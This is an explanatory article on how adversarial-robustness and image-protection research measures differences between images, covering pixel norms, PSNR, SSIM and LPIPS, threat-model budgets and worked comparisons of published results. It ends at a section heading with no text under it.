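# Comparing adversarial defences across papers: image-similarity measures and their limits

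## Two kinds of defence and the images they compare

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For images, the change is called a perturbation, which is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Some adversarial defences protect a model against perturbed images. Others perturb an image to protect it, for instance so that a generator cannot make a convincing fake from someone's portrait. For both kinds, researchers have to state how much two images differ, and they can choose among several measures, chiefly pixel norms, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The ranking of two defences can change with the measure, and a score that counts as a success in one table can count as a failure in another.

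The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda and worked out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Then they moved each value by 0.007 in the direction that would increase the error, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. The classifier's answer changed from panda to gibbon, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

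Their explanation is that much of what a neural network computes is close to a weighted sum of its inputs, so many small changes can add up. Suppose the sum has n inputs, the weights have average size m, and an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every shift then moves the sum in the same direction, for a total change of εmn. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so εmn can be large even when ε is too small to notice in any one of them. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its shifts mostly cancel out.

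Classifiers have changed a great deal since 2014 but still have this weakness. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that classify pictures as real or AI-generated. They tested a commercial detector on a generated picture that had spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market. The detector rated it fake with 70% confidence. After they added a perturbation computed on a different detector, the commercial one rated it real with 91% confidence. Averaged over seven detectors, their perturbations reduced the ability to rank fakes above real images by 65% to 87%, depending on the perturbation size allowed. Random noise under the same limits reduced it by only 10% to 16%.

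The size of the change must be limited, because an attacker free to change anything could paste a gibbon over the panda, and the classifier would be right to report a gibbon. A defence therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual form of the limit: x′ is a valid adversarial example of x if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance between images and ε, the budget, is the largest distance allowed. This assumes that a change small under D does not alter the true class, so the prediction should not change either. In image work D is usually a pixel norm. For example, a budget of 8/255 under the L-infinity norm means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

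Robustness figures depend on the choice of D. One common figure measures the worst an attacker can do within a fixed ε. Another is the average distance to the nearest successful adversarial example, measured in D. Carlini and colleagues also hold attackers to the threat model of the defence they target, so an example that is small in L-infinity does not refute a claim of robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5. Two defences tested under different distances therefore cannot be ranked by their headline figures, because the claims being tested are different. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them as a minimum because, they argue, a model that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

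### Protecting a model, protecting an image

The older kind of defence protects a model. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that recognises handwritten digits, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Those examples came from a one-step attack; an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. Detection leaves the model as it is and tries to identify and reject perturbed inputs. Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the model sees the image, and its output is a restored image. Simple purifiers smooth the image with a filter that preserves edges. Recent ones, according to *Fragile by Design* (2025), mostly rely on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Much of a purifier's appeal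 is that it works independently of the classifier behind it.

In the newer kind of defence, the defender perturbs an image to protect it. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark of such defences against deepfake generators, define the aim as choosing a transformation f that maximises L(G(x), G(f(x))) subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here G is the generator, x is the owner's picture, f(x) is the protected version that the owner publishes, and L is any measure of how far apart the two outputs are. The constraint has the same form as the one in Carlini and colleagues' definition, but the goal is to make a generator fail rather than to make a classifier err.

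Whether a defence has failed depends on the harm it was meant to prevent. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, point out that "protecting an image" covers several aims. A person may want to keep their face out of deepfakes, an artist may want to stop a generator from imitating their style, and someone else may want to block edits made from a written instruction, such as one to undress the person in the photograph. A protective perturbation that prevents one of these uses may do little against another.

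Attacker and defender also swap roles. A purifier run in front of a classifier defends it, but running the same purifier on a protected portrait is an attack on the protection. Ordinary JPEG compression or resizing can also weaken that protection unintentionally.

### Three pairs of images

A pixel norm measures the size of a perturbation as the number of values changed (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2) or the largest single change (L-infinity). PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the mean squared pixel error on a decibel scale, where higher means more similar. SSIM, the structural similarity index, combines local brightness, contrast and correlation into a score of at most 1. LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, is the distance between the features that a neural network extracts from two images, so lower means more similar. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference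 measures, which compare an image with an original. A no-reference measure such as BRISQUE scores the quality of a single image.

A full-reference score always belongs to a pair of images, and research on defences uses three different pairs.

| Pair | What closeness means | Scores the defender wants |
|---|---|---|
| Original and perturbed image | The perturbation has changed little | High PSNR and SSIM, low LPIPS |
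| Original and restored image | The purifier has recovered the picture | High PSNR and SSIM, low LPIPS |
| Generator's output from the clean image and from the protected image | The protection has had little effect | Low PSNR and SSIM, high LPIPS |

The reversal is easiest to see in a paper that uses the same measures on both pairs of images. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs photographs to disrupt instruction-following editors, one of them built on the generator Stable Diffusion 3. It reports an SSIM of 0.895 between the original and protected photographs and 0.345 between the edits made from them. Both are good results, because the protected photograph should look like the original and the edits should differ. EditShield, an earlier method in the comparison, has an SSIM of 0.653 on the edits. This higher score means weaker protection, though a reader who thought it described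 a protected photograph would take it for an improvement.

Scores on a generator's output also need a baseline. Generators start from random noise, so two runs on the same photograph normally give different pictures. Gu and colleagues remove that source of difference by using the same instruction and the same noise for both runs. A random perturbation within the same budget still gives a PSNR of 20.8 and an LPIPS of 0.280 between the two edits, compared with 19.9 and 0.318 for EditShield. Most of EditShield's LPIPS therefore appears to come from the editor's sensitivity to any noise, though 0.318 might suggest substantial disruption without the random baseline.

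For restored images, greater similarity to the original is better, as usual, but the measures can still disagree. *MANI-Pure* (2025) compares purified with clean images on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. In one of its two test series, the attacked images have an SSIM of 0.818 and an LPIPS of 0.391 before purification. The purifier REAP changes these to 0.805 and 0.255, which puts the images slightly further from the originals by SSIM but much closer by LPIPS.

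Some papers replace one image in the third pair, which again changes what the score means. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) compresses or resizes protected portraits before feeding them to the generator, then compares the outputs with those from clean portraits. A high SSIM there suggests that ordinary processing has undone the protection. *Boosting Active Defense Persistence* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the deepfake with the original photograph instead of with the clean deepfake. It explicitly marks higher SSIM as better for protected portraits, which score 0.89, and lower SSIM as better for deepfakes, which average 0.56. But a deepfake differs from the original even without protection. For StarGAN, one of the generators tested, the SSIM without protection is already 0.72, so only the drop below that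 level can be due to the defence.

Comparing the output with the original doesn't work for some defences. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the best way to stop certain editors is to make them copy the input. Their perturbation makes the editor attend so strongly to the photograph that it ignores the instruction and returns something close to the original. With the editor Flux Kontext and full-body pictures, the share of successful edits fell from 81.6% to 5.1%. Because such an output resembles the original and differs from the clean edit, SSIM would count it as a failure under Zheng and colleagues' convention and as a success under Gu and colleagues'. One of Abdel Magid and colleagues' own metrics has a similar problem. It counts low facial similarity between original and output as protection, so a perfect copy would score worst, and their method scores well only because its copies are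 poor.

With style imitation, comparing two outputs pixel by pixel makes little sense, because the artist wants to know whether the style has carried over to new subjects. *StyleProtect* (2025) uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for the protected artwork and separate measures of style for the generated pictures. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) fine-tunes a generator once on the original artwork and once on the protected version, with matched prompts and random seeds. It then rescales each style measure so that 0 means the protected artwork is as easy to imitate as the original and 1 means the generator does no better than it did before fine-tuning. The result is a disruption score, a measure of how far a protective perturbation spoils a generator's output, and unlike SSIM alone, it includes a baseline for unprotected artwork.

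### Small, similar, invisible

Researchers often confuse three properties, even for the simplest pair of images, the original and its perturbed version. A perturbation is small if its norm stays within a budget. The perturbed image is similar to the original if it scores well on PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. The perturbation is invisible, or imperceptible, if people cannot tell the changed image from an unchanged one under stated viewing conditions. An algorithm can keep the perturbation small while it runs, and anyone can compute similarity afterwards, but establishing invisibility requires an experiment with people.

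Papers label image-similarity scores inconsistently. *StyleProtect* reports PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS under "Invisibility", while Gu and colleagues call theirs input imperceptibility. The survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), lists PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as the measures of imperceptibility.

Images perturbed under the same budget can differ in how similar they remain to their originals. Abdel Magid and colleagues applied four protections to the same portraits, each with an L-infinity budget of 12/255. By LPIPS, PhotoGuard's images were closest to the originals, at 0.131 against 0.31 to 0.34 for the other three protections. By PSNR, they were furthest from the originals, at 29.0 decibels against 29.7 to 30.2. The PSNR gap is small, unlike the LPIPS gap, but a paper that reported only one measure would rank PhotoGuard either first or last for similarity.

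A good similarity score also doesn't establish that people see no change. Eddoubi and colleagues measured their own adversarial images at three budgets. SSIM fell from 0.85 at 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, while LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 and 0.40. They decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, including the smallest, because a better score supports only a claim of lower measured distortion. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares an attack with ordinary image edits. The attack, at 8/255, gives an average LPIPS of 0.067, while saving the picture as a near-lossless JPEG gives 0.006 and cropping two pixels and resizing gives 0.074. By LPIPS, the attack is about as large as the crop, yet a person who looks closely can see it on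 a minority of the images.

When researchers have asked people how perturbed images look, the answers have varied a great deal between attacks with the same budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test with four attacks, all at a budget of 16. Ten participants looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. These percentages give a clear enough ranking of the attacks, which could not have been predicted from their shared budget. They do not show how often a viewer would notice any of the attacks unprompted, because all 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to choose half.

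Computed scores may not predict it either. *SCOOTER* (2025) compares human ratings with full-reference measures and finds that even the best-aligned measure rarely correlates with the ratings above 0.3. Its images come from attacks without a norm limit, some of which recolour the whole picture, so the correlation may be higher for small, bounded noise. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a side-by-side test of bounded noise on portraits with 26 volunteers. They picked out the perturbed photograph no better than chance at 4/255, and 60.8% of the time at 8/255, the budget that Gu and colleagues use.

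## What a pixel-norm limit fixes and what it leaves open

A budget of 8/255 limits how much each pixel value can change. We can calculate what that implies for a whole image, and then separate the figures in a results table that are findings from those that the budget had already more or less determined.

An image can be treated as a list of d values between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, and one of 224 by 224 has d = 150,528. The perturbation is a list of d differences, δ₁ to δ_d, and every pixel measure summarises that list. The last two columns below give the highest value of each measure that an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows, or the lowest value for PSNR.

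| Measure | Formula | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of δᵢ that are not zero | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute values of δᵢ | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of δᵢ² | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute value of any δᵢ | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | sum of δᵢ², divided by d | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| PSNR | 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE) | 30.07 dB | 30.07 dB |

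The 1 in the PSNR formula is the square of the largest possible pixel value, so it becomes 255² for images stored as whole numbers. Since the mean squared error is the squared L2 length divided by d, PSNR is the L2 length on another scale: PSNR = 10 log₁₀(d / L2²). L2 and PSNR therefore give the same ranking of perturbations to any one picture. Over many pictures, the result depends on whether a paper averages the PSNRs or computes PSNR from the average squared error. For one image at 40 dB and another at 20 dB, the first method gives 30 dB and the second gives 23 dB, so two papers can report different figures for the same images.

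### From one limit to another

If none of an image's d values changes by more than ε, the squared differences sum to at most dε², so the L2 length of the change is at most ε√d. The mean squared error is then at most ε², and the PSNR is at least −20 log₁₀ ε, whatever the size of the image. This minimum is 30.07 dB at ε = 8/255, and it falls by 6.02 dB each time ε doubles, to 24.05 dB at 16/255 and 18.03 dB at 32/255.

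An attack that changes most pixel values by close to the limit will have a PSNR slightly above the floor, whatever pattern it uses. At a limit of 12/255, the floor is 26.5 dB. This helps to explain why the four portrait protections in Abdel Magid and colleagues' comparison had such similar PSNRs, since the limit they shared largely determined each score.

An L2 limit, by contrast, caps the total change. An L2 length of 0.5, fully used, gives a PSNR of 40.9 dB at 32 by 32 but 57.8 dB at 224 by 224, so an L2 budget can't be interpreted without the image size. It also only loosely limits the largest change. Spread evenly over a 32 by 32 picture, a length of 0.5 moves each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, but an attacker may also use all of it to move a single value by half the full range.

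An L1 limit constrains PSNR even less tightly. The sum of squared changes is at most the L1 total times the largest single change, and it is smallest when the change is spread evenly. For a 32 by 32 colour image, an L1 total of 12 can therefore give a PSNR anywhere from 24.1 dB, if twelve values flip from black to white, to 48.2 dB, if all 3,072 values change equally. For a perturbation that changes k values, L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ L1, while L2 ≤ √k × L-infinity and L1 ≤ √k × L2, so the norms can differ widely when k is in the thousands.

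A pixel-norm limit depends on the pixel scale, and scales are easy to confuse. Many generators use values from −1 to 1, where a limit of 8/255 is half as large a share of the range as on a scale from 0 to 1. A PSNR below the floor for the stated budget usually results from confusing the two scales or from comparing a resized image.

### The arithmetic against a published table

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, published figures that allow a check. They attacked classifiers of 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images under an L1 limit of 12, an L2 limit of 0.5 and an L-infinity limit of 0.03, slightly tighter than 8/255. They ran two attacks under each limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a small step that raises the classifier's error, then pulls the result back inside the limit. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks. The table gives averages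 over successful attacks on a classifier trained to resist L-infinity perturbations.

| Attack and norm | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 | 30.20 | 0.944 | 0.0080 | 0.141 |
| PGD, L2 | 40.89 | 0.993 | 0.0010 | 0.063 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 31.27 | 0.956 | 0.0076 | 0.564 |
| AutoAttack, L1 | 28.84 | 0.933 | 0.0096 | 0.166 |
| AutoAttack, L2 | 40.89 | 0.993 | 0.0010 | 0.056 |
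| AutoAttack, L-infinity | 30.95 | 0.953 | 0.0085 | 0.581 |

Both L2 rows match the predicted 40.89 dB, so these attacks used their whole budget. The floor for an L-infinity limit of 0.03 is 30.46 dB, and the two L-infinity rows lie 0.8 and 0.5 dB above it. The difference of about ten decibels that makes the L2 attacks look gentler mostly reflects the limits that the researchers chose.

The L-infinity images are closer to their originals than the L1 images are by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but the L1 images are about four times closer by Wasserstein distance, shown in the last column. The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness one would have to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. Tran and colleagues attribute the reversal to a preparatory step that rescales each image to the same total brightness and so spreads a change in a few pixels over the whole image. They judge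 that the L1 images look the worst of all, with scattered pixels of the wrong colour. One horse has a single bright red pixel on its rump, and its hind legs fade into the background.

Even without the Wasserstein column, the order isn't stable. On a second classifier, trained against all three norms at once, the L1 images score better than the L-infinity images on PSNR (30.98 against 30.75 dB for AutoAttack) and SSIM, but worse on LPIPS. The PSNRs are close even though the two attacks change the images very differently. By the inequality above, an L-infinity attack that averages 30.75 dB under a limit of 0.03 must change the image by an L1 total of at least 86 on average, while the L1 attack can't exceed 12. The L-infinity attack changes nearly every value slightly and the L1 attack changes a few values a lot, but the squared differences happen to add up to about the same total.

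On ImageNet's larger images, with all three limits halved, PGD gives 63.7 dB for L2, 50.2 dB for L1 and 37.3 dB for L-infinity. L1 and L2 limits apply to the total change across all pixels, so they become much stricter per pixel as the image grows.

### What the attacker may still choose

Three perturbations that each use the whole of an 8/255 budget can change a mid-grey photograph in different ways. Adding 8 levels to every value brightens it slightly. Adding 8 to the left half and subtracting 8 from the right half creates a vertical edge down the middle. Alternating +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel, like a chessboard, creates a fine grain. All three perturbations have the same L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms and the same PSNR of 30.07 dB, because none of these formulas uses a value's position or sign.

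The three differ in spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across the picture. A sum of squares is the same whether added over pixels or, after a Fourier transform, over frequencies. An L2 limit therefore caps the total over all frequencies, but the attacker can still put it at frequencies where viewers are more or less sensitive.

A pixel-norm limit also leaves colour unrestricted. The usual formula for brightness weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. Adding 8 levels to all three channels raises brightness by 8, while adding 8 to red and blue and subtracting 8 from green lowers it by only 1.4, yet both changes have the same norm. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a method that protects photographs against being turned into fake videos, uses this by computing its perturbation in Lab, a colour space that separates lightness from hue. Its protected photographs have the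 lowest SSIM of six methods (0.80) and the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 dB), but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). *Anti-I2V* argues that people notice such colour shifts less and that PSNR and SSIM penalise them unfairly. That may well be right, but LPIPS is also a computed score, and the comparison includes no ratings by people.

The number of values that change, and by how much, is the freedom with the largest measured effect. Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VeilLens*, compared tools that stop AI models from working out where a photograph was taken. Two of these, MM-PGD and GeoShield, add perturbations with the same L-infinity limit of 8/255. OCR-Blur blurs any text in the picture, and VeilLens itself repaints telltale details such as street signs. These are averages over 100 street scenes:

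| Method | Largest change | Pixels changed | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-Blur | 0.343 | 0.5% | 47.66 | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| MM-PGD | 0.035 | 61.3% | 45.51 | 0.989 | 0.035 |
| GeoShield | 0.031 | 99.3% | 34.16 | 0.852 | 0.273 |
| VeilLens | 0.786 | 19.7% | 28.67 | 0.920 | 0.109 |

At the same nominal limit, GeoShield's LPIPS is 7.7 times MM-PGD's. (The paper's main text lists a limit of 0.5 for MM-PGD, but the measured peak of 0.035 fits the 8/255 in its appendix, to within a rounding step.) Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to the share of pixels each method changes, but this can only be part of the explanation. From MM-PGD's 45.51 dB to GeoShield's 34.16 dB, the mean squared error grows almost fourteenfold, while the share of changed pixels grows by a factor of 1.6. The rest must come from the size of the changes. On these figures, a changed pixel typically moves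 by about 5 levels out of 255 under GeoShield and by less than 2 under MM-PGD, so MM-PGD stays much further below the limit.

The other two rows show that the largest pixel change is a poor predictor of the other measures. OCR-Blur's largest change is more than ten times 8/255, yet it has the best PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS of the four because it leaves nearly the whole picture unchanged. VeilLens has a PSNR 5.5 dB worse than GeoShield's, but its SSIM and LPIPS are clearly better.

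An L1 limit, by contrast, caps the total change but lets single values change a great deal. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much attackers depend on this freedom. They describe the spread of a perturbation by its effective support, L1² / L2², which equals k if the perturbation changes k values by equal amounts and is smaller if a few values dominate. They then reran standard L1 attacks with an added cap on the change to each value. On ImageNet pictures and a standard classifier, a cap of 4/255 reduced one attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, but reduced the median LPIPS by 68%.

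A capped attack might score better because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out as the reason for the difference in perturbation shape, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with exactly the L1 total that the capped one had used. The uncapped attack still had a median peak of 0.457 and an effective support of 215 values, compared with 0.016 and 1,770 for the capped one. So the conspicuous pixels of L1 attacks result largely from the algorithms used, at least against ordinary classifiers. Against some adversarially trained classifiers, the attacks did need large single changes.

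Two versions of one attack can also differ in LPIPS when they have the same pixel-norm limit, do similar damage and have similar SSIM. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), two versions with the same ε both reduced a detector of AI-generated images to below-chance performance and left SSIM at about 0.96, but one had an LPIPS of 0.24 and the other 0.38.

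### The same perturbation on different pictures

One attack at a fixed pixel budget can also change some images much more than others. Eddoubi and colleagues used the same attack throughout, and the mean LPIPS across images was 0.09 at 8/255 (standard deviation 0.07) and 0.24 at 16/255 (standard deviation 0.13). By LPIPS, an image one standard deviation above the mean at 8/255 (0.16) is therefore further from its original than an image one standard deviation below the mean at 16/255 (0.11). This spread supports their decision not to call the images imperceptible. They ask readers to treat the two larger budgets as bounded worst cases.

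Texture probably accounts for a good part of such differences. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack that hides parts of a photograph from vision-language models. It reports that images made with an L-infinity limit of 0.2 had lower similarity scores than images made with no fixed limit. It attributes this to the texture of the attacked region, and notes that a fixed limit can produce perturbations that are especially visible in uniform areas.

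Under any norm, the distance between an image x and x + δ is the size of δ, regardless of x. If the same δ is visible against a clear sky but not in foliage, its visibility depends on x, so no norm can represent it. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) makes this argument, and it holds for weighted norms as well as the standard four.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a pixel norm can overstate or understate how much an image changes for a viewer. A slight rotation or shift is almost impossible to notice but produces a large norm, because every edge moves onto pixels that used to hold something else. A perturbation with a small norm can delete an edge that a viewer relies on. The two-pixel crop in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* is an example of the first error. By LPIPS it was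 about level with the 8/255 attack, but it would exceed an 8/255 limit along almost any sharp edge.

### Why researchers keep the norms

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, rejects the assumption behind much of this criticism that the norm is meant to imitate human sight. Testing a classifier on images outside the dataset requires correct labels for them, and having people label every attacked image is slow and expensive. A norm limit lets researchers apply a known label to nearby images without that work. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, even if people can see the perturbation. He calls this setup a toy game that is useful for basic research but does not model real attacks.

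Goodfellow gives a reason to prefer one norm to another. He added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a handwritten 4, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and it remained an obvious 4. The L2 distance between the clean and noisy versions was 4.8, but the closest pair of digits from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. An L2 limit loose enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn some 4s into 9s. In L-infinity, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair from different classes were 0.76 apart, so a limit between the two would allow the noise without letting an attacker turn one of the digits into another from a different class. Goodfellow warns that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples, and that the choice depends on the task.

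Anyone with the two image files can compute the norms exactly in a fraction of a second, without network weights or human participants. A norm limit also defines precisely what the attacker may do, which makes proofs of robustness possible. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define a classifier F as ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. One way to prove this is to bound how fast the classifier's scores can change. If the top class leads the runner-up by g, and that lead can shrink by at most K per unit of L2 distance, then no perturbation shorter than g/K can change the predicted class. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas testing with known attacks can only show that those attacks failed. Such proofs are much harder to obtain than the norms themselves, and exact verification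 of a neural network is NP-complete.

Mangal and colleagues doubt that robustness can be proved for image similarity in general, because nobody can formally define what makes two pictures look alike, and if a second network acts as the judge, an attacker can try to fool it and the classifier together. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) shows that a proof can still use a learned distance. Its classifier assigns an image to the nearest of a set of stored examples, measuring distance between network features as LPIPS does. Since this is an ordinary Euclidean distance in feature space, the geometry of the proof carries over, and the method guarantees a minimum LPIPS-type distance that an attacker has to cover. The proof can't establish that images close by that distance look alike. That depends on how well the learned score itself holds up under attack, which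 the section on learned similarity scores discusses.

The guarantees of a pixel norm are also narrow. In Tran and colleagues' tests, the classifier trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with the L-infinity limit and 68.8% with the L2 limit, but only 10.7% with the L1 limit. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, treats resistance to small norm-bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, much as Carlini and colleagues do. The perturbations must be small because once ε is large enough to change the true class, a defence that keeps its old answer is wrong. *RobustBench* lists excessively large perturbations among the faults of an earlier benchmark.

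These arguments support norms as limits on someone who attacks a classifier, but they apply poorly to protective perturbations. There the limit binds the defender, who publishes one image and doesn't need a claim about every image within ε. The owner of a portrait wants to know whether the published version looks right, and an L-infinity limit ensures only that no pixel value has changed by more than a stated amount. Reporting the limit still helps others reproduce the setting, but since GeoShield and MM-PGD both use 8/255, it gives the owner no reason to prefer either one.

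## How SSIM is computed and where it misleads

Unlike a pixel norm, SSIM can score the same perturbation differently depending on the picture it is added to. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed it as a general-purpose measure of image quality, assuming that human vision is adapted to extracting structure from a scene. In one example, they changed a picture of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). The SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression.

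### The formula

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time, pairing each window x of the original with the window y at the same place in the changed image. The two windows have mean brightnesses μx and μy, standard deviations σx and σy, and covariance σxy, which is large when both get lighter and darker in the same places.

| Term | Formula | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance | (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1) | the means are equal |
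| Contrast | (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2) | the standard deviations are equal |
| Structure | (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3) | the patterns match, apart from brightness and contrast |

The constants keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows, where the denominators would otherwise be close to zero. C1 is (0.01 L)² and C2 is (0.03 L)², where L is the range of the pixel values. For 8-bit images L is 255, so C1 is 6.5 and C2 is 58.5. Wang and colleagues call the 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary". They set C3 to half of C2, which lets the contrast and structure terms merge, and multiply everything together:

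SSIM = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / [(μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2)]

SSIM compares two images within a window of 11 by 11 pixels, using Gaussian weights (standard deviation 1.5 pixels) that give the centre the most influence. The window moves one pixel at a time, and the published score is the average over all positions. Only identical images score 1. A window scores below zero if its pixel values in the two images vary in opposite directions strongly enough.

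The formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging. If δ is the perturbation y − x, its variance within the window is σx² + σy² − 2σxy, so

SSIM = [1 − (μx − μy)² / (μx² + μy² + C1)] × [1 − var(δ) / (σx² + σy² + C2)]

The two numerators, (μx − μy)² and var(δ), add up to the mean squared error in the window. SSIM therefore starts from the same squared error as PSNR, but divides one part by the window's brightness and the other by its contrast.

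### The same noise on flat and textured patches

Suppose noise adds or subtracts 8 grey levels at each pixel, at random and independently of the picture. Its mean is close to zero, so the luminance term stays near 1, and its variance is 64. On a flat patch, σx and σxy are zero and σy² is 64, which gives a score of 58.5 / (64 + 58.5) = 0.48. On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40, σx² is 1,600 and σy² is 1,664. The covariance is also 1,600, because independent noise adds nothing to the covariance, so the same noise gives a score of (3,200 + 58.5) / (3,264 + 58.5) = 0.98.

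The same calculation for other patches and noise levels gives these scores:

| Standard deviation of the patch | Noise of ±4 | Noise of ±8 | Noise of ±16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 0.785 | 0.478 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.802 | 0.502 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.931 | 0.770 |
| 40 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.927 |

Noise of ±16 on the most textured patch scores better than noise of ±4 on the flat one.

SSIM also distinguishes between perturbations with the same pixel norms. The three perturbations in the previous section all change every pixel by the full budget of 8/255 and have a PSNR of 30.07 dB. On a plain mid-grey image 224 pixels wide, adding 8 levels everywhere gives an SSIM of 0.998. Adding 8 to the left half and subtracting 8 from the right gives about 0.99, because only windows near the new edge score much lower. The chessboard of +8 and −8 gives 0.48.

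Average SSIM therefore depends on how textured the test images are. If a fifth of the windows in a test set are flat and the rest have a standard deviation of 40, noise of ±8 gives an average SSIM of 0.88. If the proportions are reversed, the average falls to 0.58, although the noise and its PSNR are the same. So SSIM values from different datasets can't be compared, even if two papers use the same budget and software.

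Two results from the previous section probably show this effect. Tran and colleagues' L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 had a PSNR of 31.27 dB and an SSIM of 0.956. GeoShield, on street scenes, had a better PSNR of 34.16 dB but a much worse SSIM of 0.852. For evenly spread noise, the formula gives these SSIM scores when the patches have standard deviations of about 22 and 6.5, respectively. These values are plausible because an 11-pixel window spans a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture and can contain a whole object, while in a street photograph it may contain only a piece of wall or sky. The two perturbations also differ in shape, so texture may not explain the whole gap in SSIM.

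### How much SSIM adds to PSNR

When one kind of noise is added at different strengths to a fixed set of pictures, SSIM and PSNR have to rank the results in the same order, because both fall as the noise variance grows. In *Understanding SSIM*, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) collect earlier evidence that the two measures are also closely related in practice. Dosselmann and Yang compared SSIM without its constants to mean squared error computed over the same windows, and found a coefficient of determination between 0.932 and 1 (a perfect fit) across a range of images. Horé and Ziou showed that if the two images are about equally bright, PSNR is close to a linear function of this simplified SSIM for scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller conclude that SSIM has a weak claim to be based on perception, since squared error has none.

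SSIM and PSNR are still not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues added noise to a small picture until its mean squared error was 2,500, which gave an SSIM of 0.30. They then searched for the highest and lowest SSIM possible at exactly that error. The highest they found was 0.93, for an image that preserved the original's local structure well, and the lowest was −0.54, for one that reversed its contrast in places. SSIM adds information when perturbations differ in where the error falls or how it relates to the picture. When two attacks spread similar noise over the same images, a good SSIM adds little evidence beyond a good PSNR.

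The averaging step also favours concentrated changes. A window that the defence has badly distorted usually scores around zero, so further damage to it barely lowers the average, while faint noise across the whole image lowers the score of every window. This helps to explain why VeilLens, which repaints only part of the image, had a better SSIM than GeoShield despite its lower PSNR.

### The case for dividing by texture

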